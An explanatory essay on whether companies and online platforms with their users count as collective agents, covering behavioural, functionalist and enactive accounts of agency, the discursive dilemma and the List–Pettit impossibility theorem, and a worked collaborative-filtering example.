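# Are firms and online platforms collective agents made of people and machines?

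## What does it mean to call an organisation or a platform an agent?

A collective agent is a group of people, or of people and machines, that acts as a unit to pursue its own goals. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1980s about whether companies, courts and states are collective agents. More recently, some computer scientists have claimed that online platforms are.

When someone types a query into Google Search, one page appears above all the others, and it is unclear what chose it. The obvious candidate is the ranking code, which computed the order. Another is Google, the company that wrote the code and decided what it should reward. People who dislike the result tend to blame Google rather than a program. Users' past searches and clicks also inform the ranking, so perhaps the code and its users chose the page together. These answers disagree about what is part of the system that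 chooses. They may also disagree about what something has to be like before it can choose anything.

### Five cases

The oldest case is an ordinary company with a board of directors. The directors vote on proposals, and managers and staff carry out what the board decides.

Google Search and its users form a newer kind of combination. Software ranks pages, people click on some results and skip others, and the record of these choices influences later rankings.

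YouTube's recommender picks the videos a viewer sees next. It relies on implicit feedback, which means it infers preferences from behaviour such as clicks and watch time, without asking for ratings.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, customers post small jobs, such as tagging photographs or copying figures from handwritten receipts, and thousands of workers do them for pay. The site hands out the jobs and monitors the work, but the customers decide what the jobs are.

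In the last example, people rate a chat assistant's answers as good or bad, and the company that runs the assistant uses those ratings to adjust the underlying model.

All but the first of these involve a company that owns a platform. The company and the platform are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Google the company has directors, employees, shareholders and bank accounts. Google Search together with its users includes a vast number of people who don't work at Google, and it leaves out many who do, such as the company's cooks and most of its lawyers. A platform can also change owners and keep its users, as YouTube did when Google bought it in 2006. So an argument that the company is an agent does not show that the platform with its users is one, or vice versa.

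People and a platform working together are often called a social machine. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Mark Fischetti introduced the term in their 1999 book *Weaving the Web* for processes in which people do the creative work and the machine does the administration. In *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) adapted the term to mean any machine in which humans carry out some of the subtasks, while an infrastructure with a standard interface limits what they can do and how they communicate. These people, whom they call participants, need not be willing or even aware that they are taking part, so YouTube viewers count as well as Mechanical Turk workers. The infrastructure is usually digital, but it can also be a bureaucracy's paper forms.

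### Three conceptions of agency

The least demanding conception looks only at behaviour. For Cristianini and colleagues, an agent is any system that can choose among several actions, in the sense that at least one variable in its environment comes out differently depending on the choice. The agent is autonomous if its own internal state, together with its past and present dealings with the environment, settles what it does. It is heteronomous if an outside controller settles it. An autonomous agent is goal-driven if, on average, it does better than random at bringing about some outcome. If U measures how fully the outcome comes about, the condition is:

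average U under the system's own choices > average U under random choices

The choices need not be the best available, and their effects need not be certain. The same behaviour can be goal-driven in one environment and not in another, and nothing can meet the condition where actions have completely random effects. YouTube's recommender easily meets the condition. Mechanical Turk is usually heteronomous, because customers outside the system set the tasks.

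This conception counts too many other things as agents. A thermostat that switches the boiler on at 19 degrees and off at 21 responds to its surroundings and to its own previous state, and it keeps a room warm more reliably than chance would. Almost any regular behaviour produces some outcome more reliably than chance, so an observer who picks the outcome afterwards can find a goal nearly everywhere. Passing this test is therefore only weak evidence that a firm or platform is an agent, although failing it would be strong evidence against.

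Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 book *Group Agency* shaped much of the later debate, set a more demanding test. It has three conditions, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes as necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. List's everyday example, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. In a company, a sales forecast that the board has accepted might serve as the belief and a profit target as the desire, while the staff and their budgets would provide the capacity to act.

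On this view, a state's function matters, whatever the state is made of. List therefore allows for agents with biological, electronic or social "hardware", and treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence. He does not count every collection of people as an agent. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not form one, and workers on strike remain many agents who are cooperating. His conditions are still less demanding than those of Donald Davidson, a leading figure in the analytic philosophy of action. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) explains that Davidson required an agent to have a conceptual language and a grasp of truth and falsity, and held that only human beings have these. On Davidson's view, no firm, platform or dog could be an agent.

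The third conception, the enactive one, comes out of theoretical biology and cognitive science. Its model agent is a bacterium. In a 2009 paper, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set out three requirements:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that its boundary does not depend on an observer who finds it convenient to draw one there.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment.
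- Normativity: the system regulates that activity by norms that arise from its own organisation.

A fairly exact version of the individuality requirement is that the processes that make up an agent form a network. Each process depends on at least one other in the network, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. A process that enables the network but does not depend on it belongs to the environment.

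Interactional asymmetry is harder to define, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind mostly carries it. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the agent and E for the state of the environment, and let each change in response to both: dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E). These equations treat the agent and the environment alike. But both equations hold under a set of constraints, Q, and the agent can temporarily alter some of them: Δp = H(S), where p is among the constraints in Q. Someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives from it follow almost the same path through the air, but only the diver used their muscles to change the constraints from standing on rock to falling freely.

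A system that fails any one requirement is not an agent. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors don't serve any of the body's own norms, so they are not actions. A kitten whose mother pulls it close for warmth gets what its body needs, but the mother produces the movement, so it is not the kitten's action. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the requirements, because it makes and repairs itself, it drives its own movement, and its survival depends on moving the right way.

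This conception conflicts with the behavioural one on whether an agent's goals can come from outside. Cristianini and colleagues accept that they can. American eels migrate to the Sargasso Sea, a destination no eel selected, yet each eel chooses its own movements on the way. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a system that merely optimises an externally fixed function is a model of agency. If engineers set YouTube's recommender to maximise watch time, it is a goal-driven agent on the first view but not an agent on the second. This disagreement could remain even if both sides accepted the same facts about the software.

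One way round the impasse is to rate a system on several dimensions of agency instead of asking whether it is an agent. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates a YouTube-style recommender on eight dimensions. The recommender gets roughly high ratings for goal-directedness, low to moderate for autonomy, and very low for embodiment and the capacity to reflect on its own goals. Its autonomy rating is low because the software acts only when a user prompts it. But if we count users as part of the system, the prompting comes from inside it.

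The same move works for the kitten. Tomczyk reports Fred Cummins's suggestion that an observer could treat the whole cat family as one system. The source of the movement is then internal, so the family meets the criterion. This should worry defenders of the enactive conception, because its main appeal was that the agent, not the observer, would set the boundary.

Barandiaran and colleagues left collective agency for later work. Tomczyk concludes that certain groups can be agents, and so can a person coupled closely enough with a device, even if the whole has no mind or self-awareness. The case of the person with a device is not very convincing, because on Tomczyk's own account the person supplies the intention and the sense of what is worth doing, and it is hard to see what the whole adds.

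John Mingers raised a different objection to treating groups as self-producing systems. Such a system makes its own parts, but an organisation does not make its members, who can leave it and can belong to several others at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that the parts of a social system are communications, each of which gives rise to more. That fits office life rather well, since a memo leads to a meeting, which leads to minutes. But Mingers replied that Luhmann never properly explains how the communications arise from the people.

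### The intentional stance

Nobody can see a company's beliefs, and the most influential account of how to establish that it has them is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as designed, which is how people predict what an alarm clock will do without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

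Treating a chess computer as if it had goals and beliefs works far better when playing against it than studying its circuits. Website owners treat Google Search in much the same way when they suppose that it "wants" to show useful pages and "knows" which sites link to which, and design their pages accordingly.

Dennett concluded that any system the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, "whatever its innards", as the summary in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) puts it. This may count too many things as believers. Dennett applied the strategy to thermostats, and repeated an electrician's remark that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen, a critic of the idea that groups are agents, draws a stricter rule from Dennett's writings, that the stance is legitimate only where it gives predictive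 power that no other strategy can provide. This rule excludes lightning, because physics predicts it at least as well.

Interpretivists and realists understand this kind of success differently. Interpretivists say that being an agent just is being successfully interpretable as one. Realists say that agency consists in meeting certain conditions, and that interpretability is evidence that a system meets them. Dennett claimed to be partly both, because he held that belief is an objective phenomenon that only someone who adopts the intentional strategy can discern. List prefers realism, and treats interpretability as evidence that a system meets the three conditions about representation, motivation and action.

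Suppose that YouTube's home page showed everyone the week's most-watched videos. An outsider might predict the page fairly well by assuming that the site wanted to keep people watching. A realist who looked inside would reject that assumption after finding just a tally and a sorting rule, neither of which functions as a goal. An interpretivist would need a different reason to reject it, namely that the sorting rule predicts the page better.

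Moen reads List and Pettit as interpretivists and argues that treating a group as an agent often fails to predict what it does, because members have reasons to vote strategically. If interpretability is agency, each failed prediction counts directly against the group's being an agent, whereas if interpretability is only evidence of agency, the failures weaken the case that the group is an agent but leave open what is happening inside it.

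### Consciousness, responsibility and legal personhood

Calling something an agent in any of these three senses does not imply that it feels anything, deserves blame, or has standing in court. A thing can have some of these properties, including agency, and lack others. A two-year-old is conscious, acts, and is a person in law, but nobody holds a child that young morally responsible for much. A shell company with no staff and no business is a legal person even though it does nothing.

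List separates the question of agency from those of moral agency and consciousness. Moral agency requires more than beliefs, goals and action, and an agent that meets only these basic conditions may be unable to reason about what it ought to do. Consciousness might give an artificial system a stronger moral status if it ever arose, but List regards that prospect as very hypothetical.

The difference between acting and being to blame has practical effects. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List, following Pettit, thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap between harm and responsibility. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that neither collectives nor robots can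 bear moral responsibility, but both sides can accept that the company acted.

The law grants legal personhood to companies, not to platforms. Google can own property and be sued, but the collective made up of Google Search and its users cannot, whether or not it is an agent.

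## When is a firm an agent in its own right?

Every vote and signature behind a company's decisions comes from some person, so anyone who holds that the company itself acts has to explain what there is to it beyond those people. The philosopher Peter French answered in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company has a corporate internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which fixes who holds which post and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for what counts as a decision of the company. As Fourie (2026) summarises French's claim in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, the structure subordinates and synthesises the intentions and acts of individual people into a corporate decision.

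Suppose three directors raise their hands at a board meeting to vote for closing a factory. In a restaurant the gesture would probably call a waiter, but here it closes the factory. The company's reason is the case for closure that the board adopted, even if one director voted to please the chair and another to get home early. French held that the company's decision structure entitles us to redescribe the raised hands as something the company did intentionally.

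The redescription is not enough to support French's conclusion. An auction's rules also turn a raised hand into a bid, but nobody concludes that the auction is an agent. The chart may also misdescribe how the company works. In some family businesses, people with influence over the founder make the decisions, and the board ratifies them afterwards. French's structure explains how an act can count as the company's, but not whether the company has beliefs and goals that guide what it does.

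### The indispensability argument

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some collectives do have them, and rests the argument on what social scientists need in order to explain things. It has two premises:

1. Social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of certain collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them, that is, beliefs and goals on which they act.
2. If scientists cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have at least a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.

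We therefore have a reason to believe that those collectives really are intentional agents, though other considerations might still defeat that reason.

For the first premise, List points to economics and international relations. The economic theory of the firm describes a company as maximising its expected profit given its beliefs about the market. Models of the Cold War often treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players, each with objectives and expectations about the other's next move. List admits that these explanations are somewhat simplistic. For the second premise, he draws on how people reason about physics, where we take certain forces to be real because physicists cannot explain how bodies move without ascribing those forces to them.

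The argument is a reply to people who think that talk of a group's beliefs is merely convenient. Anthony Quinton held that such talk is plainly metaphorical. He thought that when people describe the industrial working class as determined to resist anti-union laws, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. List concedes that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too amorphous to be an agent, but not about firms. A driver may find it convenient to say that a car doesn't want to start, but a mechanic can explain the trouble without mentioning what the car wants. List claims that such talk is indispensable for firms, because nobody can explain what a firm does without mentioning what it wants.

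The same test gives a reason for not counting pedestrians or strikers as collective agents. If a stampede breaks out on a crowded street, each person's movements explain it, and attributing a belief to the crowd would add nothing. Individual wishes and expectations also explain why strikers stop work, and why villagers keep up a common well even though each would gain by leaving the work to the others. The union that called the strike may be different, since it has officers, funds and past resolutions that it is expected to follow. The villagers could also become a collective agent by setting up a well committee whose decisions bind later meetings.

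List assumes in this chapter that each premise can be defended, and the first is the one that needs a defense. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, observes that an argument from social science is weaker than one from a well-established physical theory with no serious rival. Social science has rival explanations that don't appeal to group minds. Some explain large social patterns as side effects of individuals pursuing their own ends, and others don't appeal to goals at all. A reader who finds group minds incredible can also reverse the argument and conclude that, since there are none, no good theory needs them.

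The economic models are especially weak support. Milton Friedman, in a 1953 essay on method, defended the assumption that firms maximise profit without claiming that anyone in them calculates how to do so. He compared it to predicting where leaves will grow on a tree by assuming that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can. Firms that fall too far short of maximum profit tend to fail, so the survivors fit the model whatever their managers intended. If Friedman was right, the model's success is evidence about competition and very little evidence about what firms believe. The model also fits a shop with a single owner, where the obvious agent is the owner.

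List could answer that Friedman's defence shows only that the model is useful, whereas the premise is about what explanations require. That is fair, but the premise then needs different evidence. A better example would be an airline that keeps buying one type of aircraft after everyone who chose it has left, where the airline's adopted policy predicts the purchases and its current managers' private opinions do not. Even then, an individualist could say that the new managers had read the policy and saw no reason to oppose it.

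Roth finds a second kind of indispensability in Pettit's writings, one that doesn't depend on any social theory. People who share a purpose, such as running a court or a political party, can't pursue it effectively if the group's decisions contradict one another, so group consistency is a practical necessity for them. This matters because a group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent.

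### Three directors and a factory

Suppose a company's board is considering a second factory. The directors agree that the company should build it if, and only if, there is enough demand (p) and the company can raise the money (q). The three directors, Ames, Boyd and Cole, judge as follows.

| | p: enough demand | q: money available | p and q: build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | yes | yes | yes |
| Boyd | yes | no | no |
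| Cole | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent, but if the board decides every column by majority, its views are not. It accepts that there is demand and that there is money, but denies that there are both. This happens because different people make up the two majorities. Ames and Boyd accept that there is demand, Ames and Cole accept that there is money, and only Ames accepts both.

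Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges, where the outcome can depend on whether the judges vote on the verdict or on the points of law and fact that determine it.

The board has the same choice. If the directors vote only on whether to build, the answer is no. That is consistent, but it leaves the company without a view on which of the two conditions failed, and a bank or next year's board may well ask. If they vote only on p and q and derive the decision from those votes, the company accepts both premises and is therefore committed to a factory that two of its three directors think it should not build.

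When a decision depends on three premises, majority votes on each premise can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, which commits the group to the sacrifice even though all three employees oppose it.

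A group can also get into this position gradually. For example, a political party might decide by majority vote in January to cut taxes, and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, those earlier decisions are relevant, whatever most members now think of the cuts.

Voting on the premises also has a practical weakness, which is that directors can vote strategically, as Moen worries. Boyd believes that there is demand but opposes the factory because he doubts the money. He can defeat the proposal by voting no on p, which leaves Ames as the only director voting for p. The minutes will then record that the company sees too little demand, although two of its three directors believe there is plenty. The company's recorded view may be consistent and still be a poor guide to what it will do once the tactical reason for the vote has gone.

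### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Their proof concerns a group of at least two people who judge a list of propositions that includes p, q, "p and q" and "not (p and q)". For every proposition on the list, each member accepts either it or its negation (completeness) but not both (consistency). Each member also accepts anything on the list that follows from what he or she already accepts (deductive closure).

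An aggregation function takes everybody's judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. One would like the group's judgments to be complete, consistent and deductively closed as well, and the function to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the function gives an answer for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: if the members swap judgments among themselves, the group's judgments stay the same, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
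- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no function does all of this.

The table is enough to prove this for a board of three. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with the same number of supporters get the same verdict. Since p, q and "not (p and q)" have two supporters each, the board must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "not (p and q)", so by completeness it must accept "p and q". But "p and q" implies p, which the board has rejected.

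The problem is even easier to show for a board with an even number of members. If half of them accept "p and q" and half accept its negation, the two have equal support, so the board must either accept both, which is inconsistent, or reject both, which leaves its judgments incomplete. This reasoning doesn't depend on a voting threshold, so a board that switches to a two-thirds rule still cannot satisfy all the conditions at once.

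Every group that reaches coherent decisions therefore gives something up. In List and Pettit's account, a group that votes on the premises gives up systematicity, because it decides the conclusion differently from the premises, and a group that gives its chair the last word gives up anonymity. They suggest that many companies do something like the latter, since the directors have implicit authority to keep the company's positions coherent unless the shareholders revolt.

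A group can also try to avoid the awkward combinations, which means giving up universal domain. The paradox cannot arise if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees on everything with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. Ames, Boyd and Cole can't be lined up this way. Ames alone accepts "p and q", so Ames must stand at one end. Boyd must then stand next to Ames because both accept p, and Cole must stand next to Ames because both accept q, but there is room for only one of them.

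The group can also give up completeness and adopt only what a large majority supports. With k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. The factory case has three propositions, so each needs more than two thirds of the votes. On a board of three the vote must be unanimous, and the company would have no view on any of the propositions.

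### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does refute the simple account on which a firm's view on each proposition depends only on its members' views on that proposition. This account cannot be true of a firm whose views are complete and coherent, and whose procedure treats members equally and works whatever they think. After a vote on the premises, "the company thinks it should build" cannot be shorthand for "most of the directors think so", because most of them don't. Quinton's reading of group talk therefore fails for this company, even if it suits talk about the working class.

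The company's view still depends on its members, and anyone who knows how the three directors voted on p and q, and knows the rule, can easily work out the company's position on the factory. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a related objection to List and Pettit's book *Group Agency*. List and Pettit argue that a group agent must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief about one proposition must often depend on members' attitudes to others. They infer that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that nobody can predict facts about the group from facts about its members. The factory case shows that this inference is invalid, because both of their premises hold there and the company's position is still easy to predict.

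Still, predicting the group's decision requires knowing its decision rule as well as its members' votes. Virginia Held made much the same point in 1970, in a passage that List quotes. She wrote that a random collection of people is equivalent to its members, but a description of an organised group has to include how its members make decisions. The theorem gives a precise reason for this. An individualist can accept it, provided that the rule itself can be reduced to facts about individuals.

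The theorem also doesn't show that any group is an agent. It is a result about functions, so it applies equally to three strangers who answer an online survey. A pollster could collect their opinions on p and q, apply the rule for the conclusion, and publish a consistent set of collective judgments, but the strangers would have no common goal and nothing would happen as a result of the judgments.

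Unlike the survey, the company acts on the outcome of its vote. The decision to build goes into the budget, staff hire a contractor, and next year's board either treats the matter as settled or has to reverse it openly. If costs double, somebody reports it and the board reconsiders. Pettit's case for group minds, as Roth presents it, relies on this kind of conduct over time, in which the group acts on its representations and goals and changes its representations when the evidence changes. A firm has a good claim to meet List's three conditions if the positions it adopts regularly guide its conduct in this way, but a poor one if it adopts positions and then does whatever its chief executive wants, even if its voting rule is well designed.

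### Do only the members act?

A company also depends on people to carry out its decisions. If Boyd is the finance director, he may have to sign the loan for a factory he voted against. Roth argues that Pettit must explain why it is rational for individuals to take part on such terms, and warns that some natural explanations would undermine the idea of a group mind. Perhaps Boyd signs because he promised to respect the board's votes, or because he wants to keep his job. Either way, his own reasons seem to explain the signature, which makes it harder to say what the company's intention adds.

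The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez generalized from this sort of case to object that actions always originate in a company's members, and that the company carries out and shapes their intentions. He later argued that a company has only "as-if" intentionality, whereas a person's is intrinsic, because a person has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. In Fourie's account of this distinction, people may ascribe as-if intentions descriptively, because the company resembles a human being in some respect, or prescriptively, as when the law requires everyone to treat a company as though it had intentions of its own.

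List replies to the claim about where actions originate with an analogy. When a person picks up a cup, the visual cortex, the cerebellum and the muscles all contribute, but none of them is the agent. If a device that was itself an agent took over the work of the cerebellum, the person would still be the one who picked up the cup. In the same way, the company can be the agent of what it does even though each contribution comes from a member who is also an agent.

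The analogy shows that the idea of an agent made of agents isn't contradictory, but it doesn't show that companies are agents, because it starts from a whole person whose agency nobody doubts. Also, a company's members, unlike a cerebellum, can learn what the company has decided, disagree and resign, and this difference favours Velasquez.

List's argument about control is stronger. If directors vote seven to two to build a factory, no single director's vote makes the difference, because the motion would still have passed if any one of them had switched sides. The company's adopted intention does make a difference, because the factory would not have been built without it. But this is not enough to make the company an agent either. The result of a national referendum also makes a difference when no single vote does, and few people think that this makes the electorate an agent.

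The dispute over intrinsic intentionality is about what a belief is. For List, a state is a belief if it functions as one, while Velasquez requires a conscious mind. No fact about how companies make decisions could settle this. If Velasquez is right, a machine without consciousness would also have no beliefs, however well it planned.

Kirk Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) presents a more constructive form of individualism, in which only people act. Ludwig analyses statements about companies rather than dismissing them as metaphors. On his account, "The company bought the land" describes something that many people brought about, each from a particular role. These roles are real, but they consist in people's readiness to treat one another in certain ways. The finance director's signature binds the company because colleagues, sellers and courts all accept a rule under which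 it does. Similarly, a spokesperson's announcement counts as the group's because people have given the spokesperson the standing of a proxy.

The discursive dilemma does not undermine Ludwig's account, because he never claimed that a company's view is the majority view of its members. The rule for deciding about the factory is one more thing that the directors accept. A company would be a problem for his account if its attitudes or conduct could not be explained even with a full list of every participant's attitudes, roles and commitments. A three-person board is too simple to be such a case. A large firm may be one in practice, because nobody could draw up the list, but this limit on what an observer can know is weak evidence that an additional agent exists.

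### When software supplies the judgments

List and Ludwig built their theories mainly around human members. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) argue in *Hybrid collective intentionality* that this is too narrow. They first challenge the thesis in *Group Agency* that a group agent's attitudes and actions supervene on its members' contributions, meaning that the attitudes and actions cannot differ unless the contributions do.

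The philosopher Brian Epstein offers two counterexamples to List and Pettit's view. In the first, shareholders' votes are weighted by how many shares they own, so identical opinions can yield different decisions. List and Pettit can reply that the weights show up in how the members are disposed to count votes. The second is harder for them to answer. The board of a Massachusetts transport authority can raise subway fares only after an official who does not sit on the board has opened the session with a gavel. Whether the members' agreement amounts to a decision therefore depends on something an outsider did, and the members might not know whether the official did it.

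Brouwer and colleagues add the example of a company that retains a law firm to handle its legal troubles. The stance the lawyers take on the company's behalf becomes the company's stance, though it may be too technical for anyone inside the company to understand. This is a real difficulty for the thesis about members, but not much of one for Ludwig, because the lawyers are people acting as proxies under an arrangement that other people made.

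Software is harder to accommodate. In another example from Brouwer and colleagues, Starbucks believes that now is a good time to enter the Namibian coffee market, at first because the head of the relevant division believes it. The company then develops a program that picks locations for new cafés and adopts a policy of following its recommendations. If the program also recommends entering Namibia, Starbucks goes on acting as before. Brouwer and colleagues conclude that Starbucks still has the belief, now because of the software, even if no employee has an opinion on the matter. They regard taxi firms that replaced their dispatchers with software as real cases of the same kind.

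Brouwer and colleagues call an agent collective if its agency arises from a system of interacting elements, at least some of which are agents themselves and contribute by being agents. The other elements need not be agents. In an airport's security service, for example, guards watch screens and search bags, while a camera's software may classify a shape as dangerous and raise the alarm. Brouwer and colleagues find it somewhat chauvinistic to treat the camera as an extension of a guard's mind when a human could have done the camera's job, since nobody would describe a human lookout that way.

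On this account, such a collective's real attitudes are the beliefs and desires that an ideal interpreter, knowing every physical and behavioural fact, would assign to it to make the best sense of its conduct. The interpreter is only a device for stating how lower-level facts fix the attitudes, so no one has to do any interpreting, whereas Dennett starts from the actual practice of interpretation. Velasquez will not be persuaded, because the account does not require the collective to be conscious. Ludwig can reply that Starbucks follows the program only because its managers adopted that policy and its staff comply. This seems right about why the company follows the program, but it is less convincing about why the company is going to Namibia, because the reasons for that choice are in the program's data and calculations, and the managers may know nothing about them.

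In *Sociomaterial Agency Beyond Group Agency*, Ferrario (2017) proposed using the theory of judgment aggregation to model collectives of humans and artificial entities. If a forecasting model that returned "no" for demand and "yes" for finance replaced Cole on the factory board, the table and the paradox would stay the same, because the theorem concerns patterns of acceptance and makes no assumptions about minds. A model might well return inconsistent judgments, or probabilities instead of verdicts. An aggregation function that had to handle inconsistent judgments as well as consistent ones would be no easier to find. Probabilities would need either a cut-off that turned them into yes or no, or a different theory.

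Software can also take over the job of combining the directors' votes. If a program collects the votes on p and q and derives the decision, it does what the company secretary used to do, and the company's position depends on the directors as before. But if the program learns from past results how much weight to give each director, the rule no longer satisfies anonymity, and the directors may no longer know how their votes become a decision. Ludwig's analysis treats the rules of an institution as something people accept. People can accept that "the program decides" without knowing what its rule is, so the content of the rule no longer comes from their attitudes.

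Mixed groups of this kind fit poorly into existing classifications. Fourie classifies agents as legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A collective counts as human only if it consists of human individuals considered as such; otherwise it is non-human. A board made up of two directors and a forecasting model would therefore count as non-human, as animals, free-standing software and corporations already do, even though people cast most of its votes.

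A company could, at the extreme, hand every important decision to one program. Its positions would be perfectly coherent, for the same reason that a dictator's are, but they would give us less reason to believe in a group agent. Roth notes that when a charismatic leader controls a group, the leader's mind is enough to explain what the group does, just as a puppeteer's is enough to explain what the puppet does. Similarly, the company would have little agency beyond the program's own, and its employees would be carrying out instructions. A firm has a better claim to be an agent in its own right when its positions come from many contributors, human or artificial, and none of them could have settled the matter alone.

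## Can a search engine and its users together form an agent?

Millions of people's clicks inform Google Search's rankings, and hardly any of these people could settle a ranking alone. Unlike a board of directors, they never meet, vote or adopt a policy, and many of them don't know that they are contributing. Theories that start from organised groups, such as companies, therefore don't fit this case well. Cristianini and colleagues start from behaviour, and argue that a platform and its users can be one agent whatever the users think or intend.

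### The argument

Their main example is a recommender like YouTube's, and the argument has five steps:

1. A system is an autonomous, goal-driven agent if it settles its own choices and these bring about some outcome in its surroundings better than random ones would.
2. A machine is a set of specialised parts that work together to do a particular job. The parts can be of any material, so some of them can be people.
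3. A recommender's software and its users form such a machine. The software cannot make good recommendations without the users' choices, and the users choose from what the software shows them.
4. This machine settles its own recommendations, because they follow from the record of what users did and nobody outside it picks them.
5. The recommendations produce more engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched, than random ones would.

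The software together with its users is therefore an autonomous, goal-driven agent. Cristianini and colleagues also call it intelligent, meaning only that it makes informed choices in pursuit of a goal. The same argument applies to Google Search, with rankings in place of recommendations.

In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, a longer version of the paper, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo accept the objection that nothing inside this machine knows what the whole is doing, and compare the platform to John Searle's Chinese room. There, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a manual. The man, the manual and the stationery would together count as a social machine. A standard reply to Searle is that the whole room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Cristianini and colleagues take no side on that. They need only the weaker claim that a whole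 can pursue a goal that none of its parts knows about. An ant colony that moves to a better nest is a decent example.

### A filter with five videos

Collaborative filtering uses the choices of people with similar records to predict what one person will like. Suppose a small site has five videos, and "yes" means the viewer watched to the end.

| | Bread | Chess | Guitar | Knots | Lathes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
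| Ana | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Eve | yes | no | yes | ? | ? |

The site has to show Eve either knots or lathes next. A simple filter gives each earlier viewer a weight, which is the share of the first three videos on which that viewer agrees with Eve. Ana gets 1, Ben 2/3, Chloe 1/3 and Dev 0. The filter then estimates Eve's chance of finishing each remaining video by adding up the weights of the people who finished it and dividing by the total weight:

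knots: (1 + 1/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) = 2/3

lathes: (2/3 + 1/3 + 0) ÷ (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) = 1/2

Eve therefore gets the video about knots, although more people finished the one about lathes.

Eve gives up halfway through the knots video. The next visitor, Fay, has the same record as Eve on the first three videos, so Eve now counts as a viewer with a weight of 1 who did not finish knots. This lowers the score of knots for Fay to (1 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 4/9. Lathes still scores 1/2, because Eve hasn't seen it, so Fay gets lathes. If Eve had finished knots, it would have scored 7/9 and Fay would have got knots.

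Nobody decided that Fay should see a video about lathes. The engineer who wrote the formula had never heard of her, and Eve was bored. YouTube's real system uses much more information, including how long people watch and which suggestions they ignore, but each viewer's choices still affect what later viewers see. Cristianini and colleagues compare this to stigmergy, the way ants coordinate by leaving traces that guide the ants behind them.

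If the filter's estimates are accurate, it also passes the test for goal-driven behaviour. Its choice gives Eve a 2/3 chance of finishing the video, compared with 7/12 if it picked between the two videos at random.

The example also reveals a gap in the argument, because the software and its table of past choices meet the same definitions without any people. They have an internal state, they respond to their history with viewers, and they get viewers to finish more videos than would be expected by chance. So the definitions don't show that the agent includes the users as well as the software.

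Including the users creates a difficulty, because an agent has to affect something outside itself. If Eve is part of the agent, showing her a video changes nothing outside it. Cristianini and colleagues could treat earlier viewers as parts and the current viewer as surroundings, or they could look for a more distant effect, such as on what advertisers spend. They include users because the software could not do its job without them, but that isn't enough to make users part of the agent, since a fishing boat can't do its job without fish and the fish aren't part of the boat. In *Knowledge machines*, Smart describes a more careful view, that people are components of a social machine if they are part of the mechanism that produces its behaviour. He notes that finding this out usually takes observation or experiment.

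### Tasks set from outside

Cristianini and colleagues count only some social machines as autonomous. On their account, neither Mechanical Turk nor its workers are autonomous, because a customer who wants photographs labelled specifies the job and the workers follow the instructions. On YouTube, by contrast, viewers watch what they like, and no outside planner picks the next video. The same labelling work could be autonomous if a site's software worked out which photographs most needed labels and which visitors to show them to.

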